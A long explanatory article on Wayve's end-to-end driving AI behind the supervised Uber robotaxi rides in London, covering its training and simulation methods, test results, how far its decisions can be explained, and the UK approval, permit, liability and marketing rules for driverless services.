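Uber has its own agreement with Baidu. In December 2025, it announced plans to pilot Apollo Go cars in London, on the same day Lyft announced its plans with Baidu. Uber expected its pilot to begin in the first half of 2026, but the first self-driving cars it offered to Londoners came from Wayve, in September.

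Baidu competes with Wayve and supplies both Uber and Uber's main American rival. Uber also works with other suppliers elsewhere, offering Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta and Pony.ai's in Zagreb. Wayve has the advantage of carrying Uber's London passengers first, but Uber can still put another company's cars on the same app.

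## How does Wayve's software drive the car?

The London cars run an end-to-end driving model, a single neural network that turns sensor data into a path for the car to follow. A neural network is a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are learned from examples. Most earlier self-driving systems split the work into stages that engineers built separately. Wayve's design should make it quicker to move into a new city, but it makes it harder to find out why a car did what it did.

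### From cameras to a path

Wayve called the cars' six cameras and radar "surround sensors" in its launch announcement but didn't give their positions or ranges. Juergen Dickmann, a radar engineer who worked on Mercedes-Benz's early automated driving, rode in a similar Mustang near Stuttgart. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025) describes cameras covering every direction, with several overlapping views of the road ahead. The main radar faced forwards, and the car had no lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A rack of NVIDIA processors under the boot floor ran the software. The London cars may differ in details such as the number of radars.

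Each cycle starts with the latest camera images and radar readings. The network also receives the car's speed, its steering angle and ordinary satnav directions, according to an unofficial technical analysis titled *Wayve*. The directions show which road to take but not where the kerb is, so the network has to work that out from the images. It handles tens of millions of numbers ten times a second, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*.

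The network then compresses all this into a much smaller set of numbers, called an encoding. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each number stands for. It adjusts the parameters until the encoding keeps whatever helps to predict good driving, which might include the position of a cyclist or a brake light coming on two cars ahead. Wayve disclosed some of the details for LINGO-2, an experimental model from 2024. One part turned a series of camera images into short lists of numbers. It needed a series because a single image cannot show whether a pedestrian is walking or standing still. A second part combined these lists with the route, the car's speed and the speed limit to produce a path.

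The path is a plan for the next few seconds. It might consist of the car's position at every half-second, so positions closer together would mean slower driving. A simpler program, the controller, compares the car's actual position and speed with the plan and works out how far to turn the wheel and how hard to accelerate or brake. The network replaces the path as new images arrive, so the car follows only the first part of each path. If the London model also runs ten times a second, a car doing 20 mph travels about 90 centimetres between updates.

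In an old town centre, Dickmann saw the Mustang turn left through 90 degrees in a street that parked cars had narrowed to barely more than one lane. A delivery van was coming the other way. The Mustang slowed well in advance, kept to the right and completed the turn without clipping the kerb or forcing the van to brake hard. Wayve's network had learned this behaviour from examples, whereas engineers building a stage-by-stage system might have written a rule for giving way in narrow streets.

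### What if the network picks a bad path?

Wayve has disclosed less about its safeguards. Its system produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it, according to *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal. A check like this could rule out a path that crosses the likely course of a bus. It is unclear whether the safety map comes from a separate program that can overrule the network or is another output of the same network. If it comes from the same network, a bus that the network failed to detect would probably be missing from the map too.

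Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that developers cannot just add data and hope that the network's hallucinations (outputs with no basis in the real scene) go away. He said they need an architecture that is safe by design and a documented argument for how it will behave. But he is sceptical of adding hand-written rules to a learned system, which he said often combines the worst of both approaches.

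Wayve also tests each new version in simulation and puts it through an internal approval process before it goes on the road. In London the last safeguard is the safety driver, who is more independent than any software check because the driver can look through the windscreen and see a bus that the cameras or the network missed.

### How does Waymo's design differ?

Waymo built its system from separate stages. Suppose a cyclist is about to swing out around a parked van. In this kind of design, the perception stage combines the sensor readings and detects a cyclist 12 metres ahead, moving at 15 km/h. The prediction stage estimates where the cyclist might go and assigns a high probability to swinging out. The planning stage compares possible responses and selects a lower speed. A detailed map, made in advance, supplies the lane edges, stop lines and traffic light positions.

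This design lets engineers inspect the output of each stage. If the car hits a traffic cone, they can check whether the perception stage failed to detect the cone or the planning stage failed to avoid it. But each stage passes on only what its designers thought to include. The cyclist's glance over their shoulder is a good clue to what will happen next, but it is lost if the perception stage reports only position and speed. An end-to-end network can in principle use the glance, because training adjusts the whole network together, from the images to the path.

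Detailed maps have a similar trade-off. They help when a lorry hides a stop line, but someone has to make them and keep them up to date, so Waymo began in London by having people drive its cars around to map the streets. Wayve uses no high-definition maps, according to City AM's *Uber and Wayve open waitlist for London robotaxis*. In the same article, Kaity Fischer, a Wayve vice president, said that London has 20 times as much construction as San Francisco. If so, a map of London would go out of date quickly, though Fischer has an obvious interest in making that claim.

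Waymo's cars also carry more hardware. Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future* cites estimates that start at about $30,000 for converting one of Waymo's Jaguars, which has many cameras, radars and lidars. Kendall says the sensors on a carmaker's typical new system, including one lidar, cost under $2,000. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers a whole conversion and the second covers only mass-produced parts.

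The two designs have become more alike. Waymo now also uses end-to-end AI, but it told Reuters that such models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale", so it keeps its rules and maps. Kendall accepts that the old contrast is now a little unfair, since every serious developer uses neural networks somewhere.

Wayve has moved closer to Waymo on sensors. Kendall says a camera-only system can drive as well as a human, but he wants to do better than that, and considers cameras and radar all around the car, plus a lidar at the front, a good basis for driverless cars. The London Mustangs apparently have no lidar, so going driverless may take different cars as well as better software. Wayve's plans with Uber also suggest a change of cars. A February 2026 release on the website of Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, refers to putting the software in "L4-capable vehicles" from carmakers.

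### Learning from human drivers

Wayve's network learns mainly by imitation. During training, it receives a recording of a car's sensor data and produces a path. The training program compares this path with what the human driver did next, then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this across a very large number of recordings.

The recordings come from Wayve's own cars in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and from carmakers, other companies' fleets and dashboard cameras. Kendall says they add up to tens or hundreds of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Most driving is uneventful, so Wayve uses software to find scenes that are unusual or that its model handles badly, and trains more heavily on them.

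A well-known weakness of imitation is that small errors can grow. If the car drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb, the recordings contain few examples of how to get back, because human drivers rarely drift that far. The network's next path is therefore less reliable and may take the car further from anything in its training data.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much mistakes can multiply when software learns by imitation. Let *e* be the chance of a mistake at each step in the situations that human drivers get into, and let *T* be the number of steps. If the car recovered at once from every mistake, the expected number of bad steps would be *e* × *T*. If one mistake leads to others, that number can grow in proportion to *e* × *T*².

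Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake each time. In ten seconds it makes 100 decisions. If it recovers instantly from each mistake, the expected number of bad decisions is 0.001 × 100, or 0.1. If it never recovers, every decision after the first mistake is also bad. The first mistake, if there is one, comes about halfway through on average and makes the remaining 50 decisions bad, so the expected number is about 0.1 × 50, or 5. Over 20 seconds, the expected number doubles to 0.2 with instant recovery, but almost quadruples to nearly 20 without it.

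This is the worst case, and real cars often recover because lane markings and kerbs help the network correct the car's course. But the worst case explains why a model can closely match human drivers on recorded data and still drive badly.

A model that learns by imitating human drivers can also learn the wrong habit. A human driver is usually doing the same thing as a moment ago, so a model can do well in training by copying the car's recent motion. On the road, such a model might stay still after the lights turn green because it was stationary a moment before. Researchers call this the copycat problem, and KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an openly published method for training a driving model, is designed partly to deal with it.

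### How can training correct the mistakes?

The most direct remedy is to train the network on recoveries. When a safety driver takes over, the recording shows the situation the software got into and how a person got out of it. Training on many of these recordings makes recovery more likely. In the example above, if the car always recovered within five steps, the expected total would be at most about 0.5 over ten seconds and 1 over 20 seconds. The total would again grow in proportion to time, even though the network made its first mistakes just as often.

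Another remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the software tries things, gets a score for the result and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Wayve began this way. In the company's first demonstration, according to Ingenia, a car learned to drive in a day from camera footage, with occasional corrections by a safety driver. Soon afterwards, with less than 40 hours of driving data from around Cambridge, a Wayve model could drive around the block and respond correctly to traffic lights.

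Trial and error is dangerous on public roads, so developers do most of it in simulation. The simulation has to be closed-loop, which, as NVIDIA explains, means that the software's actions change the simulated world and therefore the next set of images. In a replayed recording, the video follows the human driver's route whatever the software does. A mistake then doesn't affect what the software sees next, which hides the problem Ross and Bagnell described.

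One of the clearer results comes from OpenDriveLab's World Engine, which gives a driving model extra training on simulated rare events. OpenDriveLab reports that this training cut collisions by 45.5% in simulated tests of a production driving system. The system then drove 200 km on real roads without a takeover, which is encouraging, but that distance is far too short to show whether it avoids rare crashes.

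Wayve has its own closed-loop simulator, Ghost Gym, described in *Wayve* (2026), an unofficial compilation of the company's research. The simulator rebuilds real streets from driving recordings, so engineers can replay a takeover with a newer version of the software and check whether it makes the same mistake. NVIDIA notes that simulators of this type cannot easily go far beyond what the cameras recorded.

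### Wayve's GAIA world models

World models offer a way around that limit. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, including in response to the car's own actions. Wayve put its first world model on the road in 2018. It had 100,000 parameters and simulated an image of the road measuring 30 pixels by 3, but Kendall says that was enough to train a driving model by reinforcement learning. Wayve's newer world models, called GAIA, produce realistic video.

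Wayve's paper *GAIA-2* (2025) describes the version announced that March, a model that generates high-resolution video for several camera views at once, showing roads in Britain, the United States and Germany. An engineer can specify the car's movement, the positions of other road users, the weather and the road layout. Automotive World also lists the time of day as a control. The views have to match, so that a bus leaving the left-hand view appears in the front one at the right moment.

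According to the unofficial compilation, GAIA-2 produces the video with two networks. The first compresses footage, reducing 24 frames from a single camera, or about 31 million colour values, to roughly 80,000 numbers. The second, which has 8.4 billion parameters, starts from random numbers and refines them in 50 steps until they fit the engineer's description. The first network then turns the result into video. Wayve trained the model on about 25 million two-second clips.

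GAIA-3, launched in December 2025, appears to be the newest version. It has 15 billion parameters and was trained on ten times as much data, according to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025). Wayve designed it for testing, not just for making realistic footage. For example, if a real car passed a parked lorry safely, GAIA-3 can show what the car's cameras would have recorded a metre closer, with the lorry, pedestrians and light unchanged. It can also turn an ordinary scene into a near-collision. And it can show a scene as a different model of car would have recorded it, so carmakers can reuse a set of tests on a new vehicle without driving every route again.

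The published results are limited. James reports that early studies found simulated tests "closely" mirrored real driving, and that GAIA-3 cut the rejection rate for synthetic tests fivefold. The lower rejection rate presumably means that engineers discarded far fewer generated scenes as unusable. That would make testing cheaper, but a usable scene can still misrepresent how the car would behave on the road. The match between simulated and real driving is more important, but James gives no number for it. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how often a failure in simulation also happens on the road, and how often the simulation misses a failure that happens on the road.

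*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as an open question how far realistic video improves a car's planning, beyond supplying extra training data. Simulating rare crashes is the main reason for using a world model, but GAIA-3 learned from recorded driving, which contains few crashes, so its simulated ones are based on little direct evidence. Wayve and the University of Warwick are working on a government-funded project, DriveSafeSim, to find out how far safety assessments can rely on such models.

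Waymo has built a similar tool, a world model that generates matching camera and lidar images (Waymo, 2026). In one demonstration, a vehicle drives the wrong way towards the car. Waymo says a more efficient version can run longer scenes. Waymo can also compare its simulations with nearly 200 million miles of driverless travel.

### How well does it drive in unfamiliar cities?

Wayve's main evidence that its software can cope with new places is a 2025 tour, the AI-500 Roadshow. The company took one model to cities in Europe, North America and Asia, with a person supervising, and did not retrain it for any of them. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) covers the first 90 cities, which took 90 days and more than 10,000 hours of driving, half of it in dense urban areas. Wayve's test cars had never driven themselves in 62% of these cities. But only 14% of the cities were completely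 absent from the company's data. For another 47%, it had a small amount of data from other companies' cars.

By the end of the year, the tour had reached more than 500 cities. Wayve had no earlier local data from 219 of them, according to Business Chief's *What Wayve's $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders*. These made up about half of the cities added after the first 90, so the later stages were a harder test. The unofficial compilation gives totals of 506 cities, 46,347 hours and 1.45 million kilometres, an average of about 92 hours per city. According to the compilation, the model also received a signal indicating the country and which side of the road to drive on, so it did not have to work out the basic rules from the view ahead.

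Wayve calls this "zero-shot" driving, meaning that nobody adjusted the model for the city. The tour shows that the software could drive under supervision in a very wide range of places, whereas a system dependent on detailed maps would have needed those places mapped first. The tour doesn't show how well the software drove, because a car that needed frequent help could also have completed it, and Wayve's account of the first 90 cities gives no takeover rate.

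Wayve has published relative figures for its moves into new countries. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* gives the results for the United States, and the unofficial compilation gives those for Germany and a new type of vehicle.

| Test | Extra local or vehicle data | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| First drives in the United States | None | Well below UK performance |
| United States, early training | 100 hours | 5 times better than the first drives |
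| United States, after eight weeks | 500 hours | 40 times better than the first drives |
| First drives in Germany | None | 3 times better than the first American drives |
| New type of vehicle | 100 hours | 8 times better than before the extra data |

After 500 hours of American data, the software was "approaching" its UK performance, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Kendall said hundreds of hours brought it within 10% of the company's best performance. He also said safety and smoothness carried over almost unchanged from country to country, while road signs, navigation and local rules caused most of the difficulty. For instance, drivers may turn right at many red lights in America but generally not in Germany.

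These results are good evidence that the model reuses what it has learned, because a system starting from nothing would need far more than 500 hours. They are less informative about safety, because the improvement is relative. A 40-fold improvement would mean a takeover every 40 km if the first American drives needed one every kilometre, but every 2,000 km if they needed one every 50 km. EVMagz also reports rapid improvement in Japan with a small amount of local data, but that figure is relative too.

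### Can anyone see why it made a decision?

Eiichi Akashi, Nissan's technology chief, has raised one of the main objections to Wayve's software. He told Reuters that the system was the "most advanced" but that it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Nissan's view matters because it is a Wayve customer and has been assessing the software closely.

Kendall replies that this criticism was fair five or ten years ago but that engineers now have good tools for studying neural networks. He also thinks it is naive to expect to trace a complex intelligent machine's decision to one line of code. One tool lets Wayve's engineers turn the network's encoding into a picture of what it has detected. *Wayve Perception Stack*, another unofficial analysis, describes such outputs as aids to inspection that play no part in the driving. They can show that the network detected a cyclist,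 but not that it slowed down because of the cyclist.

Wayve's most distinctive approach is to have a model explain the driving in words. For LINGO-1, released in 2023, the company recorded expert drivers in central London describing what they saw and why they acted, as a driving instructor would. The model could comment on a drive and answer questions about it, but did not control the car. Its answers were about 60% as accurate as a person's, according to the unofficial compilation. LINGO-2, which Wayve tested on public roads in 2024, could produce a path for the car and a commentary together. A passenger could ask it to pull over, or an engineer could ask why it had stopped.

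LINGO-2's explanations can be plausible without being true. It was trained to produce commentary that sounds like a driver's, but that training doesn't guarantee that a cyclist made the car slow down when the commentary is "slowing for the cyclist". Engineers could run a stronger check in simulation by removing the cyclist from the scene, and if the car still slowed down, the explanation was wrong.

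Passengers in London may not benefit from this yet. Kendall said in the podcast that the language demonstrations ran on computers outside the car because the processors in cars at the time were not powerful enough. He expected the next generation of Wayve's development cars to run them on board.

### Can anyone verify it?

Wayve's software is hard to test thoroughly, as well as hard to understand. Engineers can correct a faulty rule in a conventional program and test the part they changed. To correct Wayve's network, they retrain it on new data, which may alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault. Kendall says Wayve updates its main model month by month, so it has to repeat many of its tests each time. Dickmann, who has worked on car safety standards, expects end-to-end systems to "face their hardest questions" during European approval.

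Wayve responds by testing the data as well as the finished model. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes a method, developed by Wayve and the university's WMG department, for checking datasets against the conditions in which a car is meant to drive. If a car has to work in rain at night, for example, the check might show that its training data contains hardly any wet night-time driving. This would catch some problems early, but the network could still learn the wrong lesson from a complete dataset, so the method cannot replace testing the car.

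Siddartha Khastgir, the WMG professor who welcomed TfL's decision in August, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop but that he would not call either approach safer. His view is fairly cautious, given that his department works with Wayve, and it seems right on the published evidence.

### What about events it has never met?

Both sides of the design debate use rare events to support their case. Critics point out that a network learns from examples, and there may be none of, for instance, a sofa falling off a lorry in fog. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, argues that rules have the same weakness, because nobody can write one for every strange situation. He told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic becomes "brittle" in such cases, while human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious when they don't know what will happen next.

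Kendall says Wayve's cars already show some of this caution, slowing down in London fog and edging forward at a blocked junction until the cameras have a clear view. These examples are promising, but fog and blocked junctions are common enough to appear often in the training data. It is harder to show that the network also becomes cautious in entirely new situations. Kendall says there are "loads" of unusual combinations that are hard for the cars.

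Dickmann's drive took place in freezing temperatures but did not test the car in heavy rain, snow or low sun, which can blind a camera. He also thought the radar coverage looked sparse. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, told Reuters that Wayve's way of handling unusual events was one of several approaches that might work. But he expects it to take at least ten years to deploy driverless systems safely across the United States, probably with the help of new inventions.

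### Which London figures are missing?

Wayve has tested in London for years, so it must have detailed records of how its software performs there. It does not appear to have published how far its cars drive in London between takeovers, in testing or on Uber trips. It also does not seem to have published what share of passenger trips the software completes without help, why safety drivers step in, or how simulated results compare with real ones on London streets.

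Wayve has not published its UK benchmark for the American results either. It found that the software performed nearly as well in the United States as in Britain, but without the British figure, nobody outside the company can convert "40 times better" into a distance between takeovers.

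## What approvals would a service without a driver need?

A driverless passenger service needs four approvals. The car needs ordinary vehicle approval, an exemption called a Vehicle Special Order (VSO) and a place on the official list of self-driving vehicles. The company needs an automated passenger services (APS) permit, which it can get only if TfL consents. Wayve can keep private how often safety drivers take over in London as long as a safety driver is responsible for each car, but to run the cars without one, it would have to give government assessors detailed evidence of how well its software drives.

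The government calls this route the self-driving vehicle pilot scheme. *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), a guide by the law firm Jones Day, describes it as the first lawful way to run a fully driverless commercial service in Great Britain. Applications opened on 22 May 2026. In *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026), the government said people might be able to book journeys through operators including Wayve before the end of 2026.

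The Department for Transport expects a company to hold detailed discussions with the Vehicle Certification Agency, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles before it applies. Partners can divide the work, so Wayve might seek approval for the cars while Uber applied for the permit.

### Vehicle approval

A car normally needs a certificate showing that it meets technical rules before anyone can register it. A manufacturer can get one for a whole model, or an applicant can seek individual approval for a single car. The standard Mustang Mach-E is already on sale, so Wayve would mainly have to establish how its modifications affect the existing approval. The VCA advises applicants on which procedure to use.

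The DfT has not yet adapted the approval rules to vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls, and says such vehicles are unlikely to be approved. Zoox would therefore struggle to bring the vehicle it uses in Las Vegas, which has no steering wheel, to London.

### The Vehicle Special Order

Under section 44 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, the Secretary of State can make a Vehicle Special Order (VSO) to exempt particular cars from rules such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) handles the applications and issues the orders. The applicant has to identify each rule the cars cannot meet, explain why, and describe what it will do instead to keep them safe.

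Most of the scrutiny of the software happens at this step. The company submits a safety case arguing that the system meets the "competent and careful" standard. The VCA audits how the company develops and tests the system, reviews the safety case, and runs its own spot checks on roads, on a test track and in simulation. If the company relied on simulation, it must show that its simulator was good enough for the purpose. Wayve would have to do this for any evidence from Ghost Gym or GAIA-3, so assessors might see the comparisons with real driving that Wayve has not published.

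The assessment also covers cyber security, software updates and how the operator runs its fleet, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026). The operator must show that it can detect and respond to a fault or a passenger in trouble during a trip. If remote staff advise the cars, the operator has to account for poor mobile coverage and connection delays. It also needs an emergency plan with instructions for firefighters on how to get into a car, stop it moving and deal with its electrical system.

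An application can fail before the full review begins, because the VCA first checks whether the company and its system seem capable enough. The Secretary of State can refuse even a strong application, since the decision is discretionary.

The government can also revoke a VSO if the company breaks its conditions. The company must report serious events such as collisions within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 30 days. For a cyberattack, the first deadline is 72 hours. The company must also tell the VCA about certain hardware and software changes before making them, and the VCA decides case by case which changes must be reported. If every new version of Wayve's driving model had to be reported, the company might have to slow down its monthly updates.

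### Listing the car

A car that qualifies for a VSO is then considered for listing. Under section 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the Secretary of State lists a car if it can drive itself safely in at least some circumstances and it is lawful to use it that way. The VSO comes first because, without an exemption, it would be unlawful to use a self-driving car with an empty driving seat.

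The Secretary of State must publish the list, which can identify cars by type or by their registration details. The government could therefore list a small pilot fleet without classing every Mustang Mach-E as self-driving. Once a car is listed, its registered keeper can have its official record changed to show that it is self-driving.

Listing settles whether the car may drive itself, but the company still needs permission to run a passenger service.

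### What would the permit allow?

Sections 82 to 87 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* set out the rules for APS permits. Under section 82, each permit must specify the areas, the vehicles, the period and any conditions. For example, it might allow 50 named cars to carry passengers in Camden and Westminster for a year.

Section 83 exempts the service from taxi, private hire and bus law. A permitted car is not legally a minicab, so the rule that every minicab must have a licensed driver does not apply. The exemption covers only the areas and vehicles in the permit. If one of those 50 cars took a paying passenger on to Brent, private hire law would apply there and the trip would probably be illegal. Because the exemption includes black-cab law, a permit could in principle cover cars that people hail in the street. The DfT expects most services to work like minicabs, with passengers booking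 through an app.

The company applies to the DVSA and has to show that it is trustworthy, has enough money and can run the service competently and safely. Its plans must cover how the service will work, including where the cars park, how disabled passengers get in and out, and what happens if a passenger falls ill or someone threatens them. The DVSA reviews the documents, visits the company's operations and inspects the cars. It can do this while the VCA assesses the VSO, and does not yet charge a fee.

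Past conduct can count against an applicant, including having had a licence suspended or withdrawn. The DVSA could therefore ask Uber about TfL's two refusals to renew its London licence, though Uber won both of the resulting court cases.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) sets a maximum of five years for permits, the same as for a minicab operator's licence. But permits in the pilot period will last only about 12 to 18 months. Of the 137 people and organisations that answered a consultation question on this, 86 supported starting with shorter permits.

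Section 87 requires the DVSA to consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that a permit is likely to affect substantially. In London these could include the boroughs and the Metropolitan Police. These bodies cannot veto a permit, but their objections could lead the DVSA to add conditions or refuse it. The DVSA must also consider whether the service would help the industry learn more about serving older and disabled passengers. Every permit holder must publish reports on how it meets those passengers' needs and keeps passengers safe. These duties do not require every car to take a wheelchair.

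Section 84 provides for penalties if a company breaks its permit conditions or misleads passengers about what its permit covers. It was not in force in late July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Until it comes into force, the DVSA's main sanction is to restrict, suspend or withdraw the permit.

### Six weeks to answer

Section 85 gives TfL its veto over any service that would need a taxi or private hire licence if a person drove the car. Section 86 has a similar rule for services that resemble local buses. In London these also need TfL's consent, so a company could not avoid TfL by replacing its cars with shared minibuses like Hamburg's.

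The DVSA asks TfL for consent in writing, usually once it is satisfied that the application can go ahead. TfL then has six weeks, counting the day of the request, to answer. If it refuses, it must give written reasons. If it doesn't answer, or refuses without giving reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

TfL cannot make its consent conditional on the company running fewer cars or avoiding certain streets. It has to negotiate such changes before the DVSA asks for its consent. The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits*, encourages early talks for this reason, and these talks have no time limit.

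A properly reasoned refusal from TfL ends the application. The company has no specific right of appeal under the Act, although it could use any internal procedure TfL has for disputes. It could probably also ask a court for judicial review, which examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Even if TfL consents, the DVSA can still refuse a permit.

TfL decides again if the permit holder later asks to add cars. But if TfL becomes unhappy with a service it has approved, it can't withdraw the permit itself and would have to persuade the DVSA to act. The DVSA can restrict or withdraw a permit without TfL's consent, though it must first notify TfL and consider its views.

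### A London application with dates

Suppose a company wants to run 50 driverless cars in inner London and has already spent months talking to the agencies and TfL. Its application might go as follows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 11 January 2027 | The company applies to the VCA for a VSO and listing, and to the DVSA for a permit |
| Monday 1 March 2027 | The DVSA asks TfL for consent in writing |
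| Sunday 11 April 2027 | TfL's last day to answer |
| Friday 7 May 2027 | The VCA issues the VSO, and the Secretary of State lists the cars |
| Friday 14 May 2027 | The DVSA grants a permit that expires on 14 May 2028 |
| 14 November 2027 to 14 March 2028 | The company can apply to renew the permit |

The law fixes the six-week limit, and the renewal window runs from six months to two months before a permit expires. The other dates are guesses, because the VCA and DVSA have no set deadline for their assessments. The assessments could easily take longer for the country's first driverless fleet.

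Suppose TfL decides that the cars would block bus routes while waiting for bookings. If it refuses on 9 April and gives that reason in writing, the application ends, even if the VCA thinks the software drives very well. If it refuses in one line and gives no reasons by 11 April, the application goes ahead as though TfL had agreed.

If TfL would accept 20 cars but not 50, it needs to get the company to change its plan before 1 March. After that, it can only accept or refuse all 50. If the company starts with 20 and wants another 30 in September, the DVSA will have to ask TfL again.

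### Could a permit cover a car with a safety driver?

Under section 82, an APS permit can cover passenger services not just in driverless cars but also in cars "being used for a trial" to develop self-driving vehicles. Uber and Wayve could therefore have sought a permit for their supervised rides instead of private hire licences. The safety drivers would still have needed taxi or private hire licences, but not necessarily from TfL.

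A permit would have required the DVSA's approval as well as TfL's consent, under a scheme that had opened only in May. Private hire licences required only TfL's approval, so they were probably the simpler choice for a small supervised trial. It is also less clear how a company would apply for a permit for cars with safety drivers, because the DfT's guidance for applicants includes rules for these drivers but otherwise excludes cars that need them.

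### Who pays after a crash?

If a London robotaxi injured a cyclist on a supervised ride, the cyclist would normally have to prove that someone was at fault to get compensation. If the safety driver was careless, the car's insurer would usually pay, but after a sudden software fault the cyclist could face a harder case against the company that made or ran the software.

If a listed car was driving itself, the insurer would be liable under Part 1 of the 2018 Act. The cyclist would only have to prove that the car caused the accident, not find out whether a camera failed or the neural network produced a bad path.

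The insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible under the ordinary law, as HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains. Wayve might be responsible if a fault in the driving software caused the crash. The cyclist would already have the money while the companies argued about who was responsible. If the cyclist was partly to blame, the insurer would pay less. A court that held the cyclist 25% responsible would reduce the payment to £150,000.

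The insurer's special liability applies only while the car is driving itself. If an employee drove the car back to the depot and hit someone, the injured person would have to rely on the ordinary law. Before it can get a VSO, an operator must also have insurance that covers its liabilities, including the insurer's liability under the 2018 Act.

During the pilots, police and councils will enforce traffic law in the normal way, for instance by sending a penalty charge notice to the car's registered keeper. That works for a parking offence, but it is less clear who would be held responsible for careless driving, since the offence depends on what a driver did. The DVSA could still restrict or suspend the service.

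### What changes when the full Act applies?

The government plans to bring the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act into force in the second half of 2027. An "authorisation" will then replace listing, and the Act will divide responsibility for a driverless service between three roles.

| Role | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Makes sure the car meets self-driving standards and continues to meet them |
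| No-user-in-charge operator | Oversees trips with nobody responsible in the driving seat, and deals with maintenance and problems on the road |
| APS permit holder | Runs the passenger service, including safeguarding, accessibility and punctuality |

One company can fill more than one role. Waymo might fill all three roles for a service on its own app. If Uber and Wayve ran a driverless service together, Wayve or a carmaker could be responsible for the driving system and Uber for the passengers. Either of them, or a specialist fleet company, could oversee the trips.

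The new roles should make it clearer which company has to fix a problem than in the pilots, where the permit holder and its partners share these duties. The operator would have to fix a brake fault, and the self-driving entity would have to fix a driving model that keeps misreading a junction.

The Department for Transport expects to bar operators of no-user-in-charge vehicles from carrying passengers without an automated passenger services permit. This would make permits effectively compulsory for driverless services. Once fully in force, the Automated Vehicles Act will also bring in civil penalties for traffic infractions by authorised vehicles, which may settle some of the awkward cases from the pilot period.

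When Simmons & Simmons reviewed its progress in late July 2026, the government had not yet responded to evidence on how authorisation, enforcement and accident investigations should work. Its consultation on the safety principles for authorising cars was open until 9 September. A start in late 2027 is possible, but with so much left to do, companies would be unwise to count on it.

### Can Uber advertise "autonomous" rides?

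The government is also restricting how companies describe cars that cannot legally drive themselves. From 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons, companies marketing to British road users may use eight terms, including their other grammatical forms, only for listed or authorised vehicles: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". The main worry is that people with driver-assistance systems will stop watching the road if advertisements make their cars sound self-driving.

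The marketing rules come from the Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026, which activate an offence in section 78 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, according to Morgan Lewis' *New restrictions on advertising self-driving vehicles in the UK* (2026). The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Under the Act, a director can also be guilty if they agreed to the offence or their neglect led to it.

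The marketing rules are harder to apply to supervised rides like Uber and Wayve's. The Department for Transport's draft *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026) had no special rule for such rides, and the final regulations restrict the same eight terms. How they apply therefore depends on the general wording of the regulations and the Act.

Wayve advertises "supervised autonomous rides". The regulations restrict "autonomous" only when it describes a whole vehicle or its overall capability, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. Calling an unlisted Mustang an "autonomous car" would clearly be risky. "Autonomous ride" describes the trip, which gives the companies a reasonable defence, but a prosecutor could reply that a ride is autonomous only if the car is. The regulations make no such exception for "self-driving" or "driverless", so either word would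 be riskier in an advertisement for the rides.

Uber could also argue that section 78 does not apply to it, because the section covers the promotion or supply of a vehicle or its equipment, and Uber is selling rides. This seems fairly strong, since the next section of the Act expressly covers services as well as products. The argument is weaker if an advertisement promotes the car itself, and it protects Wayve less, because Wayve is trying to sell its software to carmakers.

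Section 79 is a bigger problem for both companies. It makes it an offence to confuse road users about whether an unlisted vehicle can travel "autonomously, safely and legally", even if the advertisement uses none of the restricted terms. "Robotaxi" and "AI driver" come under this offence rather than the list of eight terms, according to *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of a letter to the parliamentary Transport Committee. Wayve calls its main product the "Wayve AI Driver". It may not have to change the name, but it should avoid suggesting that the London cars don't need the person at the wheel.

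Both offences concern marketing aimed at a vehicle's "end-users", and it is unclear whether that includes a passenger. The Act defines an end-user as a person who "uses the vehicle" on a road, apart from those developing, making or supplying it. A passenger arguably uses the car, but the definition fits a motorist more naturally.

An advertisement that offers "supervised rides with a licensed driver at the wheel" should not breach either section. Wayve's September headline, "First-Ever Autonomous Rides" in the UK, would be harder to defend after 7 January, although the rides were described as supervised in the announcement's summary. If the government lists the cars first, the companies can use all eight terms for them.

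### How far has anyone got?

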